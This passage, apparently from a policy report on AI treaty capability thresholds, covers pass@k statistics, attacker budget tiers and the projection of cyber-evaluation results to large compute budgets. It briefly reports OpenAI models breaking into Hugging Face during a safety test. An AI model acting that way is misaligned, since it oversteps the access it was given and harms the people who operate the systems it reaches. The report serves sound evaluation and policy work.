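For a given model and suite, *a* and *b* are constants. The exponent *b* is smaller when more tasks have very low success rates. If success rates are spread evenly between zero and 100%, *b* is 1, and the unsolved share is about 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. If *b* is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes ten times as many attempts.

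Not every suite follows this law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that if success rates near zero are rare enough, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of *k*. Schaeffer and colleagues found this in Llama 3 8B, a small model. Attackers could get it to answer all the harmful prompts within the permitted number of attempts.

Scores can also level off as attempts increase if a model has no chance of solving some tasks. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on the same 290 problems. A single run solved 29% on average. The share of problems solved at least once was 39% after four runs, 45% after 16 and 46% after 32. Epoch AI guessed that this share would stay below 50% however often the model tried, but could not rule out very slow growth without a limit.

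Changing the tools helped more than adding attempts. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other model in Epoch AI's records had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have since far exceeded the 70% that Epoch AI estimated as a ceiling for all the models combined. A flat pass@k curve therefore describes only one model with one set of tools, and testers cannot use it to conclude that a successor, or the same model with better software, falls below a capability threshold.

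### Whether a lucky success shows a capability

Researchers who train reasoning models disagree about whether pass@k at a large *k* measures ability at all. *AGPO* (2026), which presents a training method, argues that it does, because only pass@k records whether any of the attempts is correct. Average performance reflects the answers a model tends to give, and majority voting or best-of-n can miss a correct solution that the model produced.

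Dragoi and colleagues object that with enough attempts, any model with a non-zero chance of solving each problem will solve them all. One of their tests used probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values. An untrained version of the model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. Someone picking from the 30 values at random would have a 97% chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results for the same reason. With four options, ten random guesses include the right one 94% of the time.

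*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a large *k* gives flawed reasoning more chances to produce a correct answer and makes models harder to tell apart. It recommends a *k* between 2 and 32.

This criticism holds for guessable answers, so a capability threshold should not combine a large *k* with multiple-choice questions or short numerical answers. It is weaker for tasks such as hacking, because a break-in does the same damage whether the model understood the system or found the flaw by chance on its 90th attempt, and a long random string is practically impossible to guess. The range of 2 to 32 is also meant for comparing training methods. The right *k* for a threshold depends on how many attempts the assumed attacker could make.

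### What zero successes prove

A state that wants to deploy a model may report that the model failed every attempt at a task. Five failures are weak evidence that it can't do the task, because a model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would fail all five about 5% of the time. By the same 5% standard, twenty failures still allow a success rate of up to 14%.

Suppose the treaty wants to exclude any model with an even chance of solving a task in 100 attempts. Testers can work out the number of failures they need in two steps:

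1. An even chance in 100 attempts means (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.5, so the success rate *p* is about 0.69% per attempt.
2. For 95% confidence, a model with that rate must have no more than a 5% chance of failing every time. This means (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, which requires *n* = 433.

The testers need 433 attempts that all fail. As a rule of thumb, they need a little over four times as many attempts as they assume the attacker will make. If they make only 100 attempts and all fail, the results are still compatible with a 95% chance of at least one success in the next 100.

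An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average. At that rate, 433 attempts per task would cost $4,330 for one task and $433,000 for a suite of 100. Pooling the tasks is cheaper but measures only the average success rate across them. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 100 tasks, testers can say with 95% confidence that its average success rate is below 0.6%, but they can't rule out a rate of 45% on a particular task.

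Epoch AI picked ten FrontierMath problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, all of which failed. This was good evidence against there being many unsolved problems that more attempts would solve. But Epoch AI acknowledges that such experiments cannot distinguish a problem the model has no chance of solving from one it has a small chance of solving. In its example, if a solution has ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, the model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Testers would need more than 3,000 failures to rule out a success rate that low.

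A few confirmed successes can show that a model has a capability, but showing that it lacks one can take hundreds of attempts per task. If the text leaves open who has the burden of proof and what they must prove, a state can make five attempts, report five failures and declare its model safe.

### Several answers within one attempt

So far, an attempt has meant one run with one result. An agent may also submit an answer, reconsider and submit another within the same run. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt and measured how much this adds. The table gives the rise in percentage points from the first submission to the models' best level.

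| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain when told whether each answer is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |

Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Feedback clearly raised the number of eventual successes on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, but its effect on the other three was not statistically significant. The gain without feedback, like the study's capability curves, depends on the user being able to recognise the right answer.

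These gains make "pass@1" ambiguous. In this study, it means one attempt with up to 999 answers, rather than the single answer allowed in most published tests that give a figure. The difference was 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over runs with and without feedback. McFadyen and colleagues had removed that exam's multiple-choice questions, which a model with 999 submissions could have solved by elimination.

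A treaty doesn't need to allow nearly that many submissions. Three or four were enough for 90% of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro. Humanity's Last Exam took 12 or 13, and TerminalBench took five with feedback and 14 without. A limit of 15 would have kept at least 90% of the gain on all five benchmarks.

A test should tell the model whether an attempt succeeded only if a real attacker would be able to find out. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. An agent in a hacking test should therefore learn whether the string it submits is correct, but a model answering open-ended questions about laboratory work should not be told whether its answers are right unless the person using it would know.

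### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also used their records to estimate the effect of dividing each budget into ten. They compared one attempt at the full token limit with ten attempts, each limited to a tenth of it, and averaged the results over six models.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
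| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Splitting the total token budget into ten short attempts gave better results on average on every benchmark, but on the first three only when the budget was close to its maximum. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting began to help at a total of 23 million to 30 million tokens, when each short attempt had at least 2.3 million. On HealthBench, it helped from a total of about 23,000 tokens.

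Part of the large gain on HealthBench may come from the grading. A language model scored the answers, and for this comparison an answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38 out of 1. When McFadyen and colleagues checked a sample against stronger models, the grader's score was more than 0.2 too high for 17% of the answers and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. They argue that errors in both directions cancel out, which is true of an average score. But pass@10 needs only one of ten answers to score above 0.38, so each extra attempt adds another chance that a grading error will turn a failure into a success.

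On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader was much more reliable, accepting only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that error rate, false successes would add at most half a point to a pass@10 score and about five points to pass@100. However, one mistake is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 0.26%, the top of McFadyen and colleagues' range, false successes could add up to 23 points to pass@100. A grader accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be too inaccurate for a threshold with a large *k*.

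On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less than older ones from splitting the budget, which the averages don't show. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts of 1 million tokens than with one of 10 million. Those results come from only 12 problems, but Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern on TerminalBench, which has 86 tasks.

A test suite that relies on many short attempts will probably understate the capabilities of new models, which can make better use of a long run. But separate attempts can still work better when the budget is large, as *When Agents Slow Down* found at up to 100 million tokens. Testers can allow for both by raising the limit for a single attempt until the score stops improving, then using the rest of the budget for further attempts.

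## Matching the budget to an adversary's resources

The total budget that testers divide into attempts should depend on whom the drafters want to stop. At AISI's average of $10 for an attempt of up to 50 million tokens, a teenager with $1,000 could make 100 attempts at breaking into one network. An intelligence service with $10 million could make a million. Drafters can handle this difference in three ways:

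- Fixed budget. Every system gets the same limits, such as 50 million tokens and ten attempts per task, whoever might misuse it.
- Adversary budget. The text names an adversary, such as a criminal group of ten people, and testers spend what that adversary could spend.
- Tiers. Testers report results at several budgets, and each budget has its own consequence. A system that reaches the threshold on a small budget might face a ban, while one that needs a large budget faces only restrictions.

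A fixed budget leaves the least room for dispute, and product security already uses a version of it. Under the European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), evaluators plan a fixed amount of time around estimated work units for each task. But a fixed budget isn't tied to any particular danger. AISI's old cap of 2.5 million tokens was clear and the same for everyone, but tests under it missed much of what the best models could do. Basing the budget on an adversary's resources at least provides a reason for the number. Tiers require more testing, but they let drafters cover both a teenager and an intelligence service instead of choosing one.

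### What a given actor could get out of a model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), who work at Google DeepMind and GovAI, argue for adversary budgets in *Position*. They start from "non-model gains", improvements that don't come from a better base model. A user can run a model for longer, put better software around it, or combine it with something the developer doesn't have, such as classified data. In one of their examples, a small Qwen model with about 4 billion parameters performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting because researchers had found a better way to use inference-time compute.

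These gains make it ever more expensive to find the most that a model can do. Goemans and colleagues call this ceiling increasingly elusive and say developers are turning to a different question: "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" Testers can approximate an answer because the actor's money and time are limited.

The proposal takes up one paragraph of a much broader paper and gives no figures for resources or time. Goemans and colleagues also concede that, even under this standard, a developer may be unable to anticipate everything users will get out of a model. The clearest example is a user with classified data, which an ordinary tester can't reproduce.

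The standard also lets developers choose their own adversary, as the EU Code does with "misuse actors", so a developer can choose one with modest resources. It would be better for a treaty to take its adversaries from a published scale.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, drew up such a scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report covers the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and sorts attackers into five "operational capacity" categories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same categories for the theft of research ideas. The last column of the table, which is not from RAND, shows how many attempts the budget would buy at AISI's average price.

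| Category | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Attempts at $10 each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 100 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 100,000 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100 | A year | $10 million | 1 million |
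| OC5 | Top state, on its highest priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 100 million |

The group that the EU Code uses for theft, with ten professionals and €1 million, is nearly identical to OC3.

RAND's budgets are for operations run by people, so they don't translate directly into compute. If each of the 100 people in OC4 were paid $100,000 a year, wages alone would use up the $10 million budget. A drafter who uses the scale should state that the dollar figure covers compute only.

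The scale is also less reliable at the top. RAND's experts agreed much more about what OC1 to OC3 attackers could do than about OC4 and OC5. RAND also warns that the full cost of an attack is a poor guide to what a state would pay for it. States stockpile and reuse tools, so one more attack costs them far less than the first.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, bases a similar scale on what attackers have spent. Its money tiers are divided at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. Zhang calls the top tier preliminary because so few cases reach it.

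These figures are what such groups could raise, which may be more than they would spend on tokens. They still suggest that a budget of $50,000 per target would cover most terrorists, and that OC3's $1 million would cover nearly all of them.

### The Common Criteria's points for difficulty

Money is only one of the limits on attackers. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, has a scale that covers many of the others. Evaluators add up points for five factors to rate the "attack potential" someone would need to exploit a flaw. The values below come from a guide by Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), except for the top of each range, which comes from O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*.

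| Factor | Easiest | In between | Hardest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Under a day: 0 | Two weeks to a month: 4 | Over six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Several kinds of expert: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Sensitive: 7 | Critical: 11 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Several custom-built items: 9 |

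In IPA's worked example, an expert breaks into a product within two weeks, using a modified version of a tool from the internet. The two weeks count for 2 points, the expertise for 6 and the tool for 4, for a total of 12. Totals up to 9 are Basic, and totals from 10 to 13 are Enhanced-Basic. The product therefore fails if it has to resist Enhanced-Basic attackers, but passes if it has to resist only Basic ones.

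The points are useful for describing what an AI system changes, though they don't convert into a token budget. For example, if a model let a layman carry out IPA's attack in an afternoon with ordinary software, the total would drop from 12 to zero. O'Donoghue's slides from May 2026 list agentic AI as a new topic under the time an attacker needs.

A treaty could also borrow the standard's rule for attacks harder than the level under test. The official methodology, Common Criteria (2022), doesn't require evaluators to look for these attacks. If they find one anyway, they report it as a "residual" vulnerability, and the product still passes. *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from Sweden's certification body, FMV, requires such reports only for attacks one category above the tested level.

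In a capability test, the equivalent would be a model that succeeds after the tester has gone over budget. The tester should report the success but not count it towards the threshold at that budget. Otherwise a rival state could keep spending until it got the result it wanted.

### What a success costs

AISI and Irregular measured cost per success by rerunning some of their private cyber tests with unusually high limits of 50 million tokens for AISI and 1,000 turns for Irregular. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for the easier challenges, up to $20 for the medium and most of the hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest.

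For the difficult challenges, the two teams then calculated the cost per success at each budget up to the limit. Both curves fell and then rose. With a small budget, almost no run succeeds, so each success is expensive. A larger budget brings the cost down until most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already made a fatal error or hit a problem the model can't solve. AISI suggests that testers find the lowest point of the curve and use it to choose a budget.

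The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guide to what an opportunist would spend, but it can be too low for a capability threshold. AISI describes a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If the short run costs $1 and the long one $10, a success costs $20 on average with short runs and about $33 with long ones. A criminal who can choose among thousands of companies would use short runs and move on after each failure. A spy who needs to get into one particular company would pay for long runs, because short runs will never breach some networks.

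Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the measure that suits a criminal attacker. A low success rate can look like a lack of capability even when an attacker could afford enough attempts to succeed. This matters most when attackers have many possible targets, can retry without consequences, and need only an occasional success.

When every attempt fails, testers can't calculate the cost per success, but they can put a lower limit on it. Twenty failures at $10 each are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 14%, and so with a cost per success as low as $72. To show at the same confidence that a success costs more than $10,000, testers would have to spend about $30,000 on attempts that all fail. When success rates are low, showing that a success costs more than an adversary's whole budget takes about three times that budget.

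### When an attack pays

lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, quotes a simple model of an attacker's profit, which Carlini and colleagues published in 2025:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit)

The number of victims matters because an attacker often pays for a discovery only once. If an agent spends $50,000 finding a flaw in a popular program, the next thousand break-ins may cost a few dollars each. O'Donoghue explains that smartcard evaluators already allow for this by rating the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it.

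AI agents can already find some website flaws very cheaply. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* lists the cost per success for a set of these flaws, next to dollar values that appear to be the rewards companies paid for the original discoveries. Agents solved a challenge listed at $18,000 for less than $1, and one listed at $20,000 for between $1 and $10. They failed on one listed at $12,000, which involved secrets that developers had left in public code. A criminal's profit may differ from the reward, and an attacker must also find the right website. But the values listed for those two solved challenges are more than a thousand times the agents' costs, so the price of tokens does not protect these sites.

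A criminal group's other costs matter more. If the group expects to earn $20,000 from a break-in, it breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of an attempt divided by $20,000.

| Costs included | Cost per attempt | Break-even success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | $10 | 0.05% |
| Compute and $100 of human work | $110 | 0.55% |
| Both, and a 1% risk of losing $50,000 if defenders trace the attack | $610 | 3% |

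If the group counted only compute, it would break even with one success in 2,000 attempts. Counting all three costs, it needs about one in 33. If the test measures single attempts and its practice tasks are as hard as real targets, the invented clause's 30% threshold is still ten times too high to protect against this group, which would already make money with a model that scores 5%.

Cerruti, in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), argues that testers should assume an economically rational attacker, one who spends in proportion to the possible gain. A model that seems safe on a small budget may not be safe against such an attacker, who might try many versions of a prompt, use other models to improve the attack, and put more compute into whatever seems to be working. Cerruti would keep fixed safety checks but state the conditions under which each safety claim holds.

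Drafters can set a budget for a criminal group without guessing its wealth if they assume it won't spend more on an attack than it expects to gain. A group with $1 million, for example, won't spend all of it to steal $20,000. The assumption works much less well for terrorists and states, who usually don't attack for profit. For them, drafters have to base the budget on what the attacker can afford.

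### States can afford almost any budget

At AISI's price, OC4's $10 million pays for a million attempts at a single task. A model that succeeds once in 1.4 million attempts would have about an even chance of solving it. With a state-level budget, every strong model may therefore cross the threshold, because few of them would fail all million attempts.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in February 2026. Zhang recounts that, after extensive testing, the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic warned that ruling out the next threshold might soon be difficult or impossible.

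Drafters can partly address this by comparing the model with what the state could do without it. If a state's own hackers can break into a network for $200,000, a model that costs $5 million per success adds nothing. Drafters can also attach a lighter consequence to the state tier, such as a duty to protect the model's weights from theft.

Neither solution helps if the parties to the treaty are mainly worried about each other. The invented clause forbids states from deploying certain systems, and a government that deploys one may also use it to attack. A ban that assumes a state-level budget would then cover almost every strong model, while one that assumes a smaller budget would underestimate what the government could do. In that case, a limit on how states use their systems would probably work better than a capability threshold.

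### How much a wrong guess matters

Any estimate of what an adversary can spend is partly a guess, and a state that dislikes a result will point this out. The effect of an error depends on the slope of the capability curve. Between 2 million and 50 million tokens, AISI's hypothetical model gains 25 points in about 4.6 doublings, or a little over five points per doubling. Setting the token limit too high or too low by a factor of two would therefore move the score by about five points, and an error of a factor of ten would move it by about 18. A rough guess is good enough for most models, but not for one close to the threshold.

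A fixed budget is also a guess, but one without a reason that anyone can check. Zhang compares naming the adversary in advance to registering a plan before a medical trial, which stops researchers from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. Two laboratories don't have to agree on the adversary, but if each names its own, readers can see that they were measuring different things.

The treaty text should still state the budget as a number. An adjudicator can check whether testers spent $10,000 on a task, but would struggle to decide what "a criminal group" can afford. Drafters can base the figure on the adversary's resources and explain their reasoning in an annex, so that later drafters know what to revise.

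### Skill, access and detection

Zhang describes an adversary by six attributes: money, technical skill with AI, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure and time. In one example, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology has less than $1,000 but can use a university laboratory and keep going for months. In another, a criminal group of five has between $50,000 and $1 million but wants results within a week.

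The criminal group's deadline limits how long an attempt can last, while its money limits how many attempts it can make. If each run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, like GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy, the group could complete about ten in a week by running them one after another. If it ran them in parallel, its $50,000 would pay for almost 300.

Testers can represent the other limits in the set-up of the test:

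- Skill. A less skilled attacker gets a ready-made scaffold, and a more skilled one gets custom software. But as Goemans and colleagues point out, a scaffold spreads freely once people know the recipe. Even the lowest tier should therefore use the best scaffold that anyone can download. Improving an agent can be cheap too: Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* considers what an attacker could do with just $36 of computing.
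- Access. An outsider starts with public information, while an insider starts with a working account. RAND puts insiders in OC3 alongside crime syndicates, although they have much less money, because access makes up for it.
- Detection. If a real defender would notice a failed attack, the practice network needs alarms, and setting one off should end the attempt. Without alarms, the test assumes that the attacker can fail any number of times without anyone noticing.

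These adjustments mostly make the test harder for the model, so a state that wants to deploy it will ask for all of them. Drafters should require evidence that a limit holds for real attackers before they build it into a tier. They should be most skeptical of the limit on skill, because a capable model makes up for an attacker's lack of skill.

Results at low budgets are useful even when drafters worry mainly about powerful attackers. Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can cause serious harm as the capabilities within everyone's reach improve, even if the most capable attackers gain nothing. They are answering the objection that the base model still limits what anyone can do with extra compute or better software. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and it reserves OC5 for a handful of priorities. Amateurs are far more numerous,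 so a model that reaches a threshold on $1,000 is more worrying than one that needs $10 million and should face the stricter consequence.

### Three tiers for the invented clause

Drafters could keep the clause's 30% threshold and its suite of 100 tasks, but replace the single test with three tiers based on RAND's scale. The adversary in the middle tier is a group, but the tier uses OC2's budget of $10,000 because RAND's definition of OC2 includes capable hacker groups making low-priority or untargeted attacks. That budget is also about as much as a group would sensibly risk to earn $20,000.

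| | Individual | Criminal group | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute per task | $1,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Attempts at $10 each | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Scaffold | Best one available to the public | Custom | Custom, with the developer's help |
| Starting point | Public information | Public information and stolen passwords | An account inside the network |
| Success rate per attempt needed for an even chance | 0.69% | 0.069% | 0.00007% |
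| Consequence if the model reaches 30% | No deployment | Deployment only to vetted customers | Notice to the other parties and protection of the weights |

A task counts as completed in a tier if the model has at least an even chance of solving it within that tier's budget. If a model reaches 30% in several tiers, the strictest consequence applies. To keep the arithmetic simple, every attempt has a limit of 50 million tokens, although a richer attacker would also make longer attempts. The example also ignores the differences in scaffold and starting point, which would raise success rates in the higher tiers.

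Suppose a model has these success rates on the 100 tasks:

| Number of tasks | Success rate per attempt | Tiers in which the tasks count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | All three |
| 12 | 1% | All three |
| 14 | 0.1% | Criminal group and state |
| 20 | 0.001% | State |
| 44 | 0 | None |

The model scores 22% in the individual tier, 36% in the criminal group tier and 56% in the state tier, so it can go to vetted customers but not to the public. With one attempt per task, its average score would be about 2%, and the original clause would allow public release. With a single state-level budget, the clause would ban the model completely.

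The cost of clearing a model also differs by tier. To show that a model stays below 30%, testers need evidence that at least 71 of the tasks are out of its reach. In the individual tier, they need 433 attempts at each of those tasks, all failures, to be 95% confident that the task is out of reach. This costs about $307,000 for all 71 tasks. In the criminal group tier the cost is about $3.1 million, which is a lot for a test but affordable for a government or a large AI company. In the state tier it is about $3.1 billion, so testers would have to estimate the result from smaller runs.

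## Estimating results at budgets too large to run

Testing one model on AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, can take nearly 18 billion tokens. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, this costs about $3,600, which almost any government could afford. If testers make each attempt much longer, they run out of time before money. By the earlier estimate, GPT-6.2 Astra needs four to six hours of writing time for a 50-million-token agent run. At the same speed, a run of 5 billion tokens would take 17 to 25 days. A run of 50 billion would take at least five months, and by then the developer would probably have released a successor.

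Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that compute costs are soaring and that some testers get far less time with new models before release. It also describes OpenAI's models breaking into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test, so a very long hacking test may itself be risky.

Testers can save some compute by repeating tasks less often. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a task once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a test may be meant to detect a single rare success. But optstop only reduces the number of attempts, and the length of each attempt is the bigger problem when a budget is too large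 to run.

The alternative is to test at small budgets and project the results to large ones. Lecture slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026) put Brown's point about high-compute use in dollars. Safety evaluations typically use less than $100 of inference, while a dedicated state could easily spend $10 million on it, so the slides call for evaluations to "project test-time compute". Going from $100 to $10 million means projecting across a factor of 100,000.

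To estimate results at a budget too large to run, a tester has to check whether the capability curve has flattened. If it hasn't, the tester has to fit a curve to the results from smaller budgets and project it to the larger one, with a stated range of error.

### Checking whether the curve has flattened

McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at the end of a capability curve from the last doubling of the budget:

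growth at the cap = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) / log10(2)

A score that rises from 29.4% at 25 million tokens to 30% at 50 million gains 0.6 points from one doubling. Since log10(2) is about 0.3, that is about two points per tenfold increase in tokens, which is above their limit of one point for a flat curve.

On the cyber suite, that verdict can depend on a single attempt. With 355 attempts, each success is worth 0.28 points. If one attempt first succeeds between 25 million and 50 million tokens, growth is 0.9 points per tenfold increase in tokens and the curve counts as flat. If two do, growth is 1.9 points and it counts as still rising. Even if none does, growth of up to 2.8 points is compatible with the results at 95% confidence. Testers should report that range of possible growth along with the verdict.

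The reasons runs ended are often better evidence. The table shows McFadyen and colleagues' figures for runs in which the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. The last column adds the first and third, which gives the score if every run that hit the cap had eventually succeeded.

| Benchmark | Solved | Model repeated its answer | Token budget ran out | Highest possible score with more tokens |
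| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 69.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 53.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 69.0% |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 79.0% |

Even an unlimited token budget could have added at most 0.3 points to these runs on SWE-Bench Pro and at most 13 on TerminalBench. These limits hold only for the same model, scaffold and stopping rule. If a model kept repeating its answer, an attacker could tell it to carry on. *When Agents Slow Down* used a similar method, resuming a session from where it had stopped if the agent quit before reaching its target budget. Testers under a treaty could do the same.

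A plateau can also come from the settings. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), a test of circuit design, ran one model at five levels of reasoning effort. Between two and six hours, the pass rate rose by 10 points at the highest setting and 6 at the second highest, and did not rise at the other three. In every run at the lowest setting that was still unsuccessful after six hours, the model had made its last change to the circuit within the first hour. A tester who used only "high", the middle setting, would have found a plateau and might have attributed it to the model.

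How an agent spends its tokens also matters. In *Interaction Scaling* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 worked on 15 hard coding tasks. When it made several attempts and submitted the best, it solved 80% with 1,000 tokens and 78% with 5,000, which looks like a plateau. When it revised its work in response to feedback, its success rate rose from 58% to 93% over the same range. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes an astronomy task on which extra time lowered the scores of agents with no background information, raised the scores of those with some, and made no difference to those with full instructions.

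AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. Its July announcement gives no figures. For a capability threshold, reach is a useful check alongside the average score, because the average can keep rising when the model has only become more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

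### Treating cut-off runs as unfinished

If the curve is still rising, testers have to fit a line to their results, and the fit will be wrong if they count cut-off runs as permanent failures. Statisticians call these runs censored, because the success might have come after the measurement stopped. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark for robots, treats a robot that runs out of time as censored and one that fails outright as never succeeding. In an agent test, a run that hit the token cap is censored, and a run in which the agent gave up counts as never succeeding.

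Testers can use this to save tokens. Suppose they make 20 attempts at a task with a cap of 10 million tokens, and four succeed while the other 16 hit the cap. They pick five of the 16 at random and let them continue to 50 million tokens, and two of these succeed. Six successes in 20 attempts would be 30%, but 11 of the attempts never had a chance to continue. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, the standard method for censored data and the one *PhAIL* uses, multiplies the failure rates of the two stages:

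success rate at 50 million tokens = 1 − (16/20) × (3/5) = 52%

This design uses at most 400 million tokens, compared with up to a billion for 20 full attempts, but its estimate is less precise. Two successes in five are compatible with a true rate between 5% and 85%, so the overall rate, estimated at 52%, could be anywhere from 24% to 88%. Testers would need to continue many more than five attempts to decide a close case.

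*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) presents a more general method for agents. Before each task, the method gives an upper bound on the number of interactions the agent will need to succeed. It then divides a limited budget among the tasks and uses statistical weights to correct for the runs it stops early. The researchers proved a guarantee on how often the bounds hold and tested the method on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following.

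Testers can also read the scores at smaller budgets off a single long run, as McFadyen and colleagues do. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) found that this assumption can fail. Its prompts were almost identical except for the stated time limit, yet the agent's performance at the same point in a run varied significantly with that limit. Testers who combine runs into one curve should therefore give the agent the same information about its budget in every run.

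### Three curves through the same two results

Suppose a model scores 5% at 2 million tokens and 20% at 50 million, and the parties want to know whether it would reach the invented clause's 30% threshold at 500 million. Each of these curves passes exactly through both results:

| Shape of the curve | Score at 10 million tokens | Score at 500 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Levels off at 25% | 12.5% | 24% |
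| Adds the same number of points with every doubling | 12.5% | 31% |
| Levels off at 100% | 10.3% | 43% |

On the first curve, the model stays below the threshold at any budget. On the second it is just over, and on the third it is well over. An extra test at 10 million tokens would hardly help, because the curves differ there by only about two points, too little to detect reliably with 355 attempts.

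The first and third curves use a formula that ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) fitted to the work of five models on 134 long tasks:

score at time *t* = ceiling / (1 + (midpoint / *t*)^β)

The midpoint is the time when the score reaches half its ceiling, and β sets how steep the curve is. The table uses tokens instead of time. Averaged over all the tasks, this formula had a typical error of 0.39 points, compared with about 0.40 for three other S-shaped curves and 0.72 for a curve that gains equally from every doubling. The EdgeBench results therefore favour a curve that levels off, whereas AISI's cyber results so far fit equal gains per doubling. Until a curve starts to level off, its ceiling is hard to estimate from the data, and the ceiling has the largest effect on the projection.

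The formula also works only for averages. On individual EdgeBench tasks, scores stayed flat for hours, jumped suddenly or moved irregularly. The fit improved steadily as ByteDance averaged over more tasks. A projection can therefore support a claim about a suite of 100 tasks, but not a claim about whether a model could break into one particular network.

Gains on a suite can slow as the token budget grows even if the agent isn't getting stuck on any task. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that in every block of 10 million tokens an agent has a 50% chance of solving an easy task and a 2% chance of solving a hard one. In the first block, 26% of the runs succeed. Of the runs still going, 18% succeed in the second block and 12% in the third, because most of the easy tasks are already solved. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that a curve of success against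 task length cannot distinguish this case from one in which the agent does get stuck, but repeated runs at the same task can. If the agent gets stuck, an attacker wastes money on a longer run, but if the hard tasks are merely hard, every further 10 million tokens gives the attacker another 2% chance of success.

### Projecting a time horizon

AISI estimated that the 80% time horizon of the most capable models rises from about two hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. If the horizon is proportional to the budget raised to some power, a sevenfold rise for a twentyfold budget gives the exponent:

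log(7) / log(20) = 0.65

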